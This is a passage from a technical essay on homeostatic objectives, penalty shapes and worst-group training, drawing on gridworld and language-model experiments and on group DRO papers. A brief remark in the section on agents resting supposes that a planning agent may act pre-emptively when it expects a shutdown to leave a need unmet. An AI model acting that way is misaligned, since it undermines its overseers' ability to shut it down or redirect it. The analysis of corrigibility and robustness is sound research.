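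The obvious repair is to add the group's total deviation as an objective. With the same weight of 10 on the square of the total, each room's deviation falls from 0.05 to 0.0005. But the designer has to know beforehand which deviations to group. Opposite errors also cancel in a total, so fifty rooms that are too warm and fifty that are too cold by the same amount would count as no deviation.

### Linear penalties

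If the penalty is proportional to the deviation $s$, the score is $rs-ws$, which falls as $s$ grows whenever $w$ exceeds $r$. The agent then holds the target exactly, and it treats a hundred deviations of 0.05 as ten times worse than one of 0.5.

But if $r$ exceeds $w$, the agent gains from every further unit of deviation and leaves the set point permanently. The table compares penalties with different exponents, all with a weight of 10. The exponent corresponds to $n/m$ in the drive.

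| Penalty | Standing error at *r* = 1 | Standing error at *r* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10*s* | 0 | no limit |
| 10*s*^1.5 | 0.004 | 1.8 |
| 10*s*² | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| 10*s*⁴ | 0.29 | 0.79 |

The order in the last column reverses the order in the first. Penalties that are strict near the set point are lenient far from it, so a designer who doesn't know how large the outside rewards will be can't tell which penalty is safer. Using the sum of a linear and a squared term helps both near the set point and far from it. With a penalty of $2s+10s^2$, the agent stays on target at $r=1$ and drifts by 0.9 at $r=20$.

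The linear term still makes the agent react to nearly every disturbance. Suppose each correction carries a fixed penalty of 0.001, and the agent Considers only the current step. It corrects any deviation above 0.001 if the deviation penalty is linear, but only those above 0.032 if it is squared. If random disturbances of about 0.01 arrive at every step, the agent with the linear penalty makes a correction almost every time, and the one with the squared penalty roughly once in ten steps. The more frequent corrections add wear to a thermostat's boiler, and they cause many more side effects if an agent's interventions have any.

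### Running between food and drink

Maximin has a related fault when an agent has more than one need. When food and water are at 0.981 and 0.980, maximin puts all the weight on water, and one sip moves all of it to food. Squared penalties would give the two almost equal weight and leave the agent free to continue with whichever it was doing. An invented example shows how maximin leads to the running back and forth that *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* warns about. Food and water are four steps apart. The agent loses 0.01 of each per step, and each step at a source adds 0.05 of what the source provides. It always goes for whichever level is lower, and stays where it is if they are equal. When it arrives at the water, water is 0.05 behind. The first drink closes the gap and the second puts water 0.05 ahead, so the agent leaves after two steps. A full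 round takes 12 steps, in which it gains 0.10 of each and loses 0.12. Starting from 0.9, it runs out of both after about 500 steps, even though both sources are inexhaustible.

If the agent stays for $k$ steps at each source, its net gain per round is

$$0.05\,k-0.02\,(k+4)=0.03\,k-0.08$$

so it has to stay for at least three steps to survive. An agent that applied maximin to whole trips instead of the current levels would work this out, since constant switching lowers the minimum it can expect. The fault belongs to agents that use the present minimum to decide what to do next. Softer rules such as MORE have a milder version of it.

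### Dead bands and hysteresis

Engineers prevent needless corrections in two standard ways. A dead band is a range around the set point in which deviations carry no penalty. Hysteresis makes the response depend on what the system is already doing. A thermostat with hysteresis switches the heating on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C, and at 20 °C it leaves the heating as it is.

In the food-and-drink example, hysteresis means the agent leaves a source only when the other level has fallen behind by some margin. With a margin of 0.10, it stays for four steps and gains 0.04 of each per round. With 0.15, it stays for six and gains 0.10, but the levels swing more than with the smaller margin, where each drops by 0.12 while the agent is away. The right margin also depends on the distance between the sources. If they are 20 steps apart, the agent must stay for 14 steps, which requires a margin of 0.35.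 No fixed margin suits every environment, and a margin that is safe for food may be far too wide for oxygen.

Dead bands fit the idea that a need has a good range rather than a single best value. Pihlakas's *Research agenda for training aligned AIs* proposes target ranges for most biological and emotional objectives. But a dead band adds to the standing error. The agent is indifferent inside the band, so any outside reward takes it to the edge. If the band extends 0.1 from the set point and a squared penalty starts there, the agent in the earlier example settles at 0.15 instead of 0.05.

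A penalty that jumps at the edge prevents the agent from crossing it, as long as the jump exceeds what the agent could gain by crossing. An agent that faces random disturbances then has to keep some distance from the edge, and that distance depends on how well it can predict the disturbances.

### Gridworld agents with food and water needs

*From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024; revised November 2025) presents a set of tests for how well agents handle such needs. The agent moves on a grid with 25 free tiles. In one task, it collects food without limit. In another, its score drops if its food level falls below a lower threshold or rises above an upper one, so the range between them is a dead band. A third task has thresholds for both food and drink.

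Pihlakas tested three standard learning algorithms, DQN, PPO and A2C, each with three kinds of neural network. He trained each agent for about a million steps, tested it on 100 episodes of 400 steps, and repeated this 100 times. He also tested the language model GPT-4o-mini, but only once per task, to save money. For comparison, he included an agent that acted at random and one that followed handwritten rules. The table gives average scores on maps that changed between episodes, using the best of the three networks for each algorithm.

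| Task | Random | DQN | PPO | A2C | GPT-4o-mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food without limits | 0.85 | 19.88 | 9.46 | 0.62 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food with thresholds | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.28 | −92.29 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink with thresholds | −181.76 | −182.10 | −184.48 | −184.54 | −185.50 | 16.12 |

DQN and GPT-4o-mini collected unlimited food about as well as the handwritten rules did. With thresholds, every learning agent scored about the same as random movement or worse. The handwritten rules scored above zero in both tasks, so the needs were easy to meet. When the map stayed the same throughout, the best DQN agent improved to −72.91 with one need and −169.57 with two, still far below zero.

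Pihlakas included the thresholds to catch agents that eat too much, but the scores suggest that the worst agents ate too little. GPT-4o-mini's score with two needs is exactly twice its score with one. An agent can't be at the food and the water at the same time, so it could hardly have overconsumed both as badly as one alone. Most likely it consumed neither. On the fixed map, two of the three A2C agents scored the same −92.75 with one need, and all three scored the same −185.50 with two. The random agent, which finds food only occasionally and by chance, does slightly better than that.

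If so, these agents were far from their set points and had large deficits and large penalties, so flat incentives can't be the reason they didn't learn to eat and stop. The experiments don't identify the cause. Some of the DQN agents were also unreliable, doing well in 95% of trials and failing badly in the other 5%.

### Language models that keep consuming

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) removed the map in *BioBlue* and kept only the numbers. At each step, a language model reads the current level of one or two needs and chooses how much to consume. Consumption can't be negative. A random change then lowers the level by about 1 on average. The model gets a reward of 1 for each unit it consumes. There is no penalty within 10 units of the target. Beyond that, the penalty is 10 for each unit of distance from the target, so it jumps from 0 to 110 when the deviation rises from 10 to 11. Because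 the penalty depends only on the current level, the penalty-free range is a dead band, though Pihlakas and Kuriakose call it a hysteresis band.

They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, in ten runs of 100 steps each. The models saw the complete history and each reward separately, without a total, but weren't trained on these rewards. Both often behaved sensibly for tens of steps, but with two needs, some runs then went badly wrong.

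In one run, the model kept the first need within its band to the end while the second kept rising. It consumed 310 units of the second resource at step 96, then 315, 320 and 325 over the next three steps. At step 99, it received a reward for consuming the 325 units and a penalty of 109,840. The second need ended 10,978 units above its target. In another run, GPT-4o mini consumed 5 units of the second resource at nearly every step from step 67 and finished 131 units above the target.

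Flat incentives could explain an agent that drifts inside its dead band or sits at the edge, but not a level thousands of units outside. At most, the band may have contributed to the first run's failure. Its second need had reached 10 above the target without any penalty when the model added another 10 units. But the next reading was 24 above with a penalty of 240, and the model soon resumed consuming. In GPT-4o mini's run, the steady consumption started at 31 above the target, when the penalty shown to the model was already 310.

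The models made a similar mistake in a task without set points. They divided up to 10 units per step between two totals, with a logarithmic reward for each and a penalty for imbalance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into the first total from step 11 onwards and ended with totals of 1,076 and 154. By then, adding 10 units to the first total earned a reward of 0.9, while adding them to the second would have earned 6.3, and the imbalance penalty was 460 per step. GPT-4o mini did the same with the other total, even though it had been told in its instructions that balance was beneficial.

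Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several explanations. One is that training has taught the models to add objectives up linearly, which favours pushing a single one to the extreme. This doesn't fit the numbers very well, because the penalties were hundreds of times larger, so a model that simply added up the displayed rewards would have stopped consuming. A better explanation is that the models increasingly continue the pattern of their own recent answers. The sequence 310, 315, 320, 325 looks much more like the continuation of a number series than the pursuit of a reward. The abstract of another version of *BioBlue* proposes this explanation and calls it an open question why the failures occur only with more than one objective.

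The history isn't needed to do the task well, so rerunning the test without it would be an easy way to check whether imitation causes the failures. If they disappeared, imitation would be the likely cause, and changing the penalty's shape would do little good. The sample is small and the models are old, so the results are weak evidence about current models. They do show that displaying a correct penalty to a model doesn't guarantee homeostatic behaviour.

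### Agents that rest when their needs are met

Near-indifference also has advantages. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* describes an agent that has to make 100 paperclips. It stops once it has made about that many and its other objectives are in a comfortable range, and doesn't look for tiny improvements. Such an agent should do less damage than one that always finds something to optimize. It should also be easier to redirect, because it has no strong reason to prevent people from giving it a new task.

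This works only if acting carries a penalty. Otherwise, the agent has no reason to pass up even a minute improvement. When the penalty for a deficit is squared, a modest penalty for acting is enough. If the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that it made 99 paperclips instead of 100, the expected deficit penalty is 0.01 at a weight of 1, so a recount with a larger penalty isn't worthwhile. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that the whole batch is missing, the expected deficit penalty is $0.01\times100^2=100$. The agent therefore ignores small errors but keeps checking for large ones as long as it considers them possible.

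An agent indifferent enough for its operators to redirect easily is also easy for anyone else to redirect, for the same mathematical reason that it leaves a standing error. This hardly matters for an objective such as room temperature, but when the objective concerns harm to people, a designer has good reason to include a linear term and accept an agent that never treats a small harm as negligible.

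Rest also depends on what the agent expects. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which rats received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days, the drop gradually disappeared because the rats had learned to warm up when the cue came. On the ninth day, the cue came without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. The rats were at their set point when the cue came, and left it because they expected a disturbance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned to do the same, since acting early reduced the total deviation. An artificial agent that plans ahead may also act when all its needs are met, for instance if it expects a shutdown to leave one of them unmet later.

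## Worst-group training when the data are noisy

A homeostatic agent close to its set points has little to correct, but a faulty sensor can still show it a deficit. Rules that put the worst-off objective first are especially vulnerable to such errors because they act on the lowest reading, which is more likely than the others to be too low. Machine learning researchers have run into this problem when training models on whichever group of examples has the highest error.

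### The lowest of several readings

Suppose ten objectives have the same true level, and the agent measures each with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation $\sigma$. Each reading is right on average, but the lowest of the ten is on average $1.54\sigma$ too low, because it is the one with the most negative error. The bias is $0.56\sigma$ with two objectives and $2.51\sigma$ with a hundred. Averaging $n$ readings of each objective divides the bias by only $\sqrt{n}$, so an agent with a hundred objectives needs about 20 readings of each to match the bias of an agent that reads two objectives once.

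Objectives with noisy measurements also get priority. If ten objectives are equally well off and all but one are measured exactly, the noisy one reads lowest half the time. Maximin then gives it all the effort, although it needs no more help than the others.

Under a negative exponential, noise raises an objective's average weight even if the agent never compares it with anything. For a true level $x$ and an error $\varepsilon$,

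$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-(x+\varepsilon)}\big]=e^{-x}\,e^{\sigma^2/2}$$

so noise multiplies the average weight by 1.65 at $\sigma=1$ and by 7.4 at $\sigma=2$. With the penalty $\exp(cd)$, the relevant quantity is $c\sigma$. At $c=5$, an error of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 is enough for the factor of 1.65. Half of the readings still give the objective too little weight, but a few very low ones more than make up for them. At $\sigma=2$, a reading two standard deviations too low multiplies the weight by 55.

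Squared deviation doesn't have this problem, because its weight is proportional to the measured deficit and the errors cancel on average. Under the logarithm, noise matters mostly near depletion, where the geometric mean also magnified small errors.

### A survey of twenty patients

A falsely low estimate can lead an agent to help the wrong group. In a hypothetical case, an agent has one extra nurse to send to one of two clinics and wants to maximize the lowest share of patients who receive adequate care. In the large clinic, the share is 60%, based on the records of 2,000 patients. In the small clinic, the true share is 70%, but the agent has surveyed only 20 patients, and 11 of them (55%) reported adequate care. About one survey in nine would give a result that low or lower. The agent would send the nurse to the small clinic because its estimated share is lower, though she would raise the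 share there by only 2 percentage points, compared with 10 in the large clinic.

| | Nurse goes to the large clinic | Nurse goes to the small clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest share according to the readings | 55% | 57% |
| Lowest share in reality | 70% | 60% |

Maximin sends the nurse to the small clinic, so the patients who are really worst off miss a 10-point gain. Squared deviation, the logarithm and the exponential penalty at $c=5$ would all send the nurse to the large clinic despite the false reading, but the exponential penalty at $c=20$ would not.

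More clinics make the mistake more likely. With ten small clinics, all truly at 70%, there is a 70% chance that at least one survey comes out at 55% or lower.

### Training on the group with the highest loss

A model with good average accuracy can still fail on a rare kind of example. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested a remedy known as group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. The developer divides the training examples into groups, and the model learns to minimize

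$$\max_g L_g(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $L_g$ is its average loss on group $g$, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. This is maximin with the sign reversed. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples. To keep training stable, the algorithm doesn't jump to the worst group at each step but gradually increases the weights of groups with high losses.

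One of their datasets, Waterbirds, contains pictures of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, so a model can do well on average by using the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, the task is to determine whether one sentence follows from another, and words such as "never" are a misleading clue. The table shows worst-group accuracy for each method, including a simpler one that samples all groups equally often.

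| Dataset | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Group DRO | Change in average accuracy, ordinary training to group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | −3.5 points |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | −2.0 points |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | −1.4 points |

The worst group gains between 11 and 41 points, and the average falls by at most 3.5. This is strong evidence for putting the worst-off first when groups have a misleading clue and reliable labels.

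Group DRO's gains depend on keeping the model from memorizing its training data. When a large neural network fits every training example, every group's loss is near zero, so no group stands out as the worst. With standard settings, ordinary training and group DRO both reached 41.1% accuracy on CelebA's worst group. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, ordinary training reached 25.0% and group DRO reached 88.3%.

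Small groups are the easiest to memorize. In one Waterbirds run, test accuracy was 15.4 points below training accuracy for the smallest group and 1.0 point below for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group and $C$ is a constant. At $C=2$, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 and 0.03 for a group of 3,500. The correction raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%. At $C=4$ it was too large, and small groups improved at the expense of large ones.

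The small clinic needed the opposite correction because a fresh survey made it look worse off than it was. A group that the model has partly memorized looks better off than it is, so the right correction for a small group depends on where the estimate comes from.

### Wrong labels in one group

Stopping early has a disadvantage when some labels are wrong, because a model that can't memorize those labels will have a persistent loss on them. If 20% of a group's labels are randomly flipped, learning that generalizes to new examples can't bring the group's average cross-entropy loss below 0.50. Worst-group training then keeps concentrating on that group, much as a controller keeps working toward a set point it can't reach.

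In *Focus on the Common Good*, Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021) trained a simple classifier on two groups of 450 examples and one of 100, with 20% of the labels flipped in one of the large groups. Group DRO trained only on the group with the flipped labels. Its loss on the worst test group was 0.35, compared with 0.25 for the paper's own method, and its learned parameters varied almost six times as much between runs.

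In another of their experiments, the labels were correct, but one group had two examples and the other two had 499 each. The best classifier for the middle group was a compromise between the best classifiers for the other two. Group DRO gave half the training weight to the two examples, and its worst loss was 0.77, compared with 0.59 for the alternative.

Piratla and colleagues' method trains on the group whose examples do most to reduce the average loss over all groups. Fitting random label errors in one group doesn't help the model predict the others, so the method mostly ignores those errors. But it could also neglect a group if fitting that group would raise the loss on the others, and such a group may well be the worst off.

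The same issue could arise in training current language models. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies group DRO to reasoning problems grouped by difficulty. Problems with a wrong answer key would tend to end up in the hardest group, because correct solutions to them are marked wrong.

### Discarding the highest losses

Often nobody has recorded which group each example belongs to. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) studies versions of DRO for this situation. One, CVaR (conditional value at risk), trains on the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest losses. The average loss on the worst tenth of examples is at least as high as the average loss on any group that makes up a tenth of the data, so reducing it protects every group of that size. However, mislabelled examples also tend to have high losses. If 2% of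 the labels are wrong and $\alpha$ is 10%, mislabelled examples can make up a fifth of what the model trains on.

Zhai and colleagues showed this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend within two years. On the original 5,049 training examples, CVaR and a second version of DRO were less accurate than ordinary training, and their accuracy fluctuated. The researchers then removed the 200 examples with the highest losses, retrained the model, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 examples. Both versions of DRO became stable and accurate. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training became only slightly less accurate, but both versions of DRO became much worse again.

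The flipped labels are better evidence than the 1,000 removed examples. Even the best models in the study predicted only about 70% of outcomes correctly, so many of the removed examples were probably not errors but records of people whose behaviour nobody could have predicted from the data.

Their repair, DORO, discards the fraction $\varepsilon$ of examples with the highest losses in each batch and applies DRO to the rest. The table shows worst-group accuracy with 95% confidence intervals. (CivilComments is a collection of online comments that the model has to check for toxic content.)

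| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR with discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 ± 0.2% | 68.2 ± 0.3% | 69.1 ± 0.1% |
| CelebA | 53.9 ± 2.0% | 66.4 ± 2.3% | 72.2 ± 3.1% |
| CivilComments | 64.6 ± 2.5% | 63.9 ± 4.4% | 68.0 ± 2.1% |

Discarding also made training steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy during training fell from 21.5 to 16.8 points, but was still about twice that of ordinary training. The comparison somewhat favours DORO, which has one more setting to tune than DRO. Zhai and colleagues chose the settings by worst-group accuracy and selected the final models on validation data with group labels, which a developer in this situation wouldn't have. With the second version of DRO, discarding raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA by only 0.6 points.

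The discarded examples may be the people the rule is meant to protect. CelebA's smallest group in this study makes up about 0.8% of the data, so a developer who discards 1% could remove the whole group. Worst-group accuracy was highest at $\varepsilon=0.5\%$ and dropped when the researchers discarded more. Their theory requires $\varepsilon$ to be at least the share of outliers in the data. If 5% of the labels are wrong and the smallest group makes up 2% of the data, $\varepsilon$ must be at least 5%, which is enough to remove the whole group.

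Zhai and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the worst group's loss, but it is too loose to rule this out. At $\varepsilon=0.5\%$ and a group share of 0.8%, their limit is at least $27\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the assumed bound on the root mean square loss over all examples. That bound alone implies that such a group's average loss can't exceed $\sigma/\sqrt{0.008}$, or about $11\sigma$. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that the algorithm has no proof of convergence and can fail even at estimating an average from contaminated data.

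A softer rule still needs a filter for outliers. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) proposes a smooth rule that gives more weight to bad cases without considering only the worst one. This rule still tends to give outliers too much influence, so the paper adds a filter like DORO's.

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) gives extra weight only to groups with a simple description. JTT, a method without this limit, gives extra weight to examples with high losses, and it mainly picked out the mislabelled ones. No simple description separates randomly flipped labels from the rest, so the limited method didn't favour them. The limit would also deny extra weight to people who are badly off for a complicated reason, such as a rare combination of illnesses.

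### Subtracting the best achievable loss

Some groups have high losses even when every label is correct, because their outcomes are harder to predict. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, give a small example. One quantity is always 0.1, and another is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model must make the same prediction for both, either 0.3 or 0.6, and its loss is the squared error.

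| Prediction | Loss on the constant | Loss on the coin toss | Highest loss | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Even the best possible prediction, 0.5, would have a loss of 0.25 on the coin toss. DRO nevertheless selects 0.6 over 0.3, which lowers the loss on the coin toss by 0.03 but raises the loss on the constant by 0.21. Agarwal and Zhang subtract from each group's loss the lowest loss that any available model achieves on that group. The difference is the regret, and minimizing the highest regret selects 0.3. The same correction keeps a level generator away from mazes without an exit.

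They also give an example in which their method does worse. Three models have these losses on two groups (with 0.51 standing for any number slightly above 0.5):

| Model | Loss on group 1 | Loss on group 2 | Highest loss | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret selects B, although C is far better for group 2 and only slightly worse for group 1. Model A is useless for group 2, but its perfect result on group 1 gives both B and C high regret there, so C's advantage on group 2 doesn't affect the choice. DRO selects C, which Agarwal and Zhang consider arguably the right choice. They suggest that such cases can arise when the best models for different groups differ greatly, possibly because of overfitting.

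The best achievable loss is hardest to estimate for rare groups. In general, the guaranteed error is of order $B/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $B$ is the largest factor by which the test data may over-represent any kind of example. For a group that makes up 1% of the data, $B$ is 100, so the same guarantee requires 10,000 times as many examples as it would if the test data had the same distribution as the training data. This is an upper limit, and real models may need far fewer.

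Subtraction can also hide a disadvantage that someone could remove. Suppose a hospital's model makes poor predictions for one group of patients because nobody recorded the symptoms that matter for them. With the existing records, no model can do better, so the group's regret is zero. From the group's high loss, the hospital could have seen that something was wrong and that it should collect other data.

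### Pulling small samples towards the average

The small clinic's false reading had a different cause, since the agent had simply asked too few patients. Statisticians deal with this by shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards the overall average, and pulls hardest on those from small samples. For a reading $y$ and an overall average $m$, the new estimate is

$$m+k\,(y-m)\qquad\text{with}\qquad k=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}$$

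where $s$ is the standard deviation of the sampling error and $\tau$ is that of the true levels.

Suppose clinics average 70% and their true levels have a standard deviation of 5 points. For the survey of 20 patients, the sampling error is about 10 points and $k$ is 0.19, so the reading of 55% becomes 67%. The large clinic's reading moves only from 60% to 60.5%, so that clinic now has the lowest estimate and gets the nurse.

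Now suppose that only 40% of the small clinic's patients really receive adequate care, and that the survey also finds 40%, or 8 out of 20. The estimate is 64%, so the nurse still goes to the large clinic. The small clinic would come first only if the survey found 4 or fewer out of 20. The agent overlooks these patients because it asked so few of them. If it had asked 40 patients and still found 40%, the small clinic would have come first.

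The result also depends on $\tau$, which is hard to estimate from a few clinics. If the true levels had a standard deviation of 15 points, the false reading of 55% would become 59.8%, and the small clinic would again get the nurse it didn't need.

### Language models and small groups of users

Developers have begun to use worst-first rules so that language models don't serve only the majority's tastes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers with a high predicted reward. MaxMin-RLHF trains a separate reward model for each group of people and then improves the language model for the group with the lowest predicted reward.

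The comparisons can be very noisy. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that an automatic tool flagged 39% of the 321,600 human comparisons in HH-RLHF, a common dataset, as potentially wrong. The share of real mistakes could be much lower, because people disagree more about ambiguous questions. A tool trained mostly on the majority's comparisons can also flag a minority's sincere preferences as errors, so filtering out flagged comparisons risks removing those preferences from the data.

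Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, tested what happens to MaxMin-RLHF when the group with the lowest reward is also small. They simulated two groups of users and varied the minority's share of the comparisons. In a task about film reviews, the majority wanted short texts and the minority wanted short, positive ones. In a maths task, both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority preferred brief ones and the minority detailed ones. In the researchers' own method, SharedRep-RLHF, the groups' reward models share a layer that learns from everyone's comparisons, and only a small final part is specific to each group. This has a similar effect to shrinkage, because the reward model for a group with few comparisons also draws on the other groups' data. The table shows the minority's average score.

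| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, shared layer | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

With the true rewards instead of learned ones, maximin gives the minority 0.808 on reviews and about 0.41 on maths. Much of the shortfall under MaxMin-RLHF therefore comes from errors in the learned rewards rather than from the maximin rule.

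Sharing helped small minorities in both tasks, but on maths it hurt them once they supplied 15% of the comparisons. Style made up 80% of each group's score in the maths task, and the two groups wanted opposite styles. The shared layer probably pulled the minority's reward model towards the majority's preferred style when the minority had enough data to do without it. The review task suited the method better because the researchers had made both groups prefer short texts. On maths, MaxMin-RLHF also did better with a 1% minority than with a 5% one, so differences between training runs may explain part of the pattern.

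The paper also analyzes how much data the method needs to identify the worst-off group. The number of comparisons that is sufficient grows with the inverse fourth power of the gap between that group and the next (measured by how evenly each group's rewards spread over possible answers), so halving the gap can require 16 times as much data. If two groups are almost equally badly off, mistaking one for the other does little harm at first, but an agent that attends only to one can leave the other behind.

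Mukherjee and colleagues also subtract an allowance for uncertainty from the predicted rewards, but it is the same for every group, so it doesn't change which one comes last. A separate allowance for each group would make the smallest groups look worst because they are small. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes a related precaution, training several reward models and using their lowest prediction. All the models estimate the same reward, and the low estimate is intentional because it makes the language model less likely to exploit answers on which the reward models disagree. With five equally noisy models, the lowest prediction is on average 1.16 standard deviations too low. If a developer did this separately for each group and then took the minimum over groups, the group with the noisiest reward models would get priority.

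### Averaging over time

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, let past results as well as the latest ones decide which group comes first. Their language models, with up to 3 billion parameters, learn to predict how groups from different countries or parts of society answer survey questions. After each training step, a group's running score keeps 80% of its old value and takes 20% from the new reward. The group's weight is proportional to

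$$e^{(1-h)/0.1}$$

where $h$ is the running score. This is an exponential penalty with $c=10$, steep enough for noise to matter. If the rewards had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, using only the latest reward would raise a group's average weight by 65% before the weights are scaled to add up to 1. The running score cuts the errors to a third, and the increase falls to about 6%. The method also switches to a plain average when the groups' rewards differ by less than about 10% of their mean, so that tiny differences don't determine the weights. Like hysteresis in a thermostat, this makes the agent slower to respond to a real change.

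Srewa and colleagues report better results in most of their tests than with either the plain average or the strict minimum. Alignment with the worst-off group was up to 28% higher than under the average. They didn't vary the noise, so they can't tell how much of the benefit came from steadier estimates and how much from learning from all groups at once.

A running score also doesn't remove constant errors. In these experiments, the groups' preferences came from a fixed model that predicts survey answers. If the model mispredicts one group's answers, that group's running score settles at the wrong value, and the group's weight stays wrong throughout training.

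The same bias affects comparisons of finished models. Suppose a model is truly 80% accurate on each of ten groups, and each group has 100 test examples. The lowest of the ten measured accuracies will average about 74%. If one group were truly at 60% and the others at 80%, the lowest would average about 60%, with almost no bias. Worst-group accuracy therefore understates the results of models that perform equally well on all groups. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends reporting averages and subgroup results together, with the uncertainty of the estimates for small groups.
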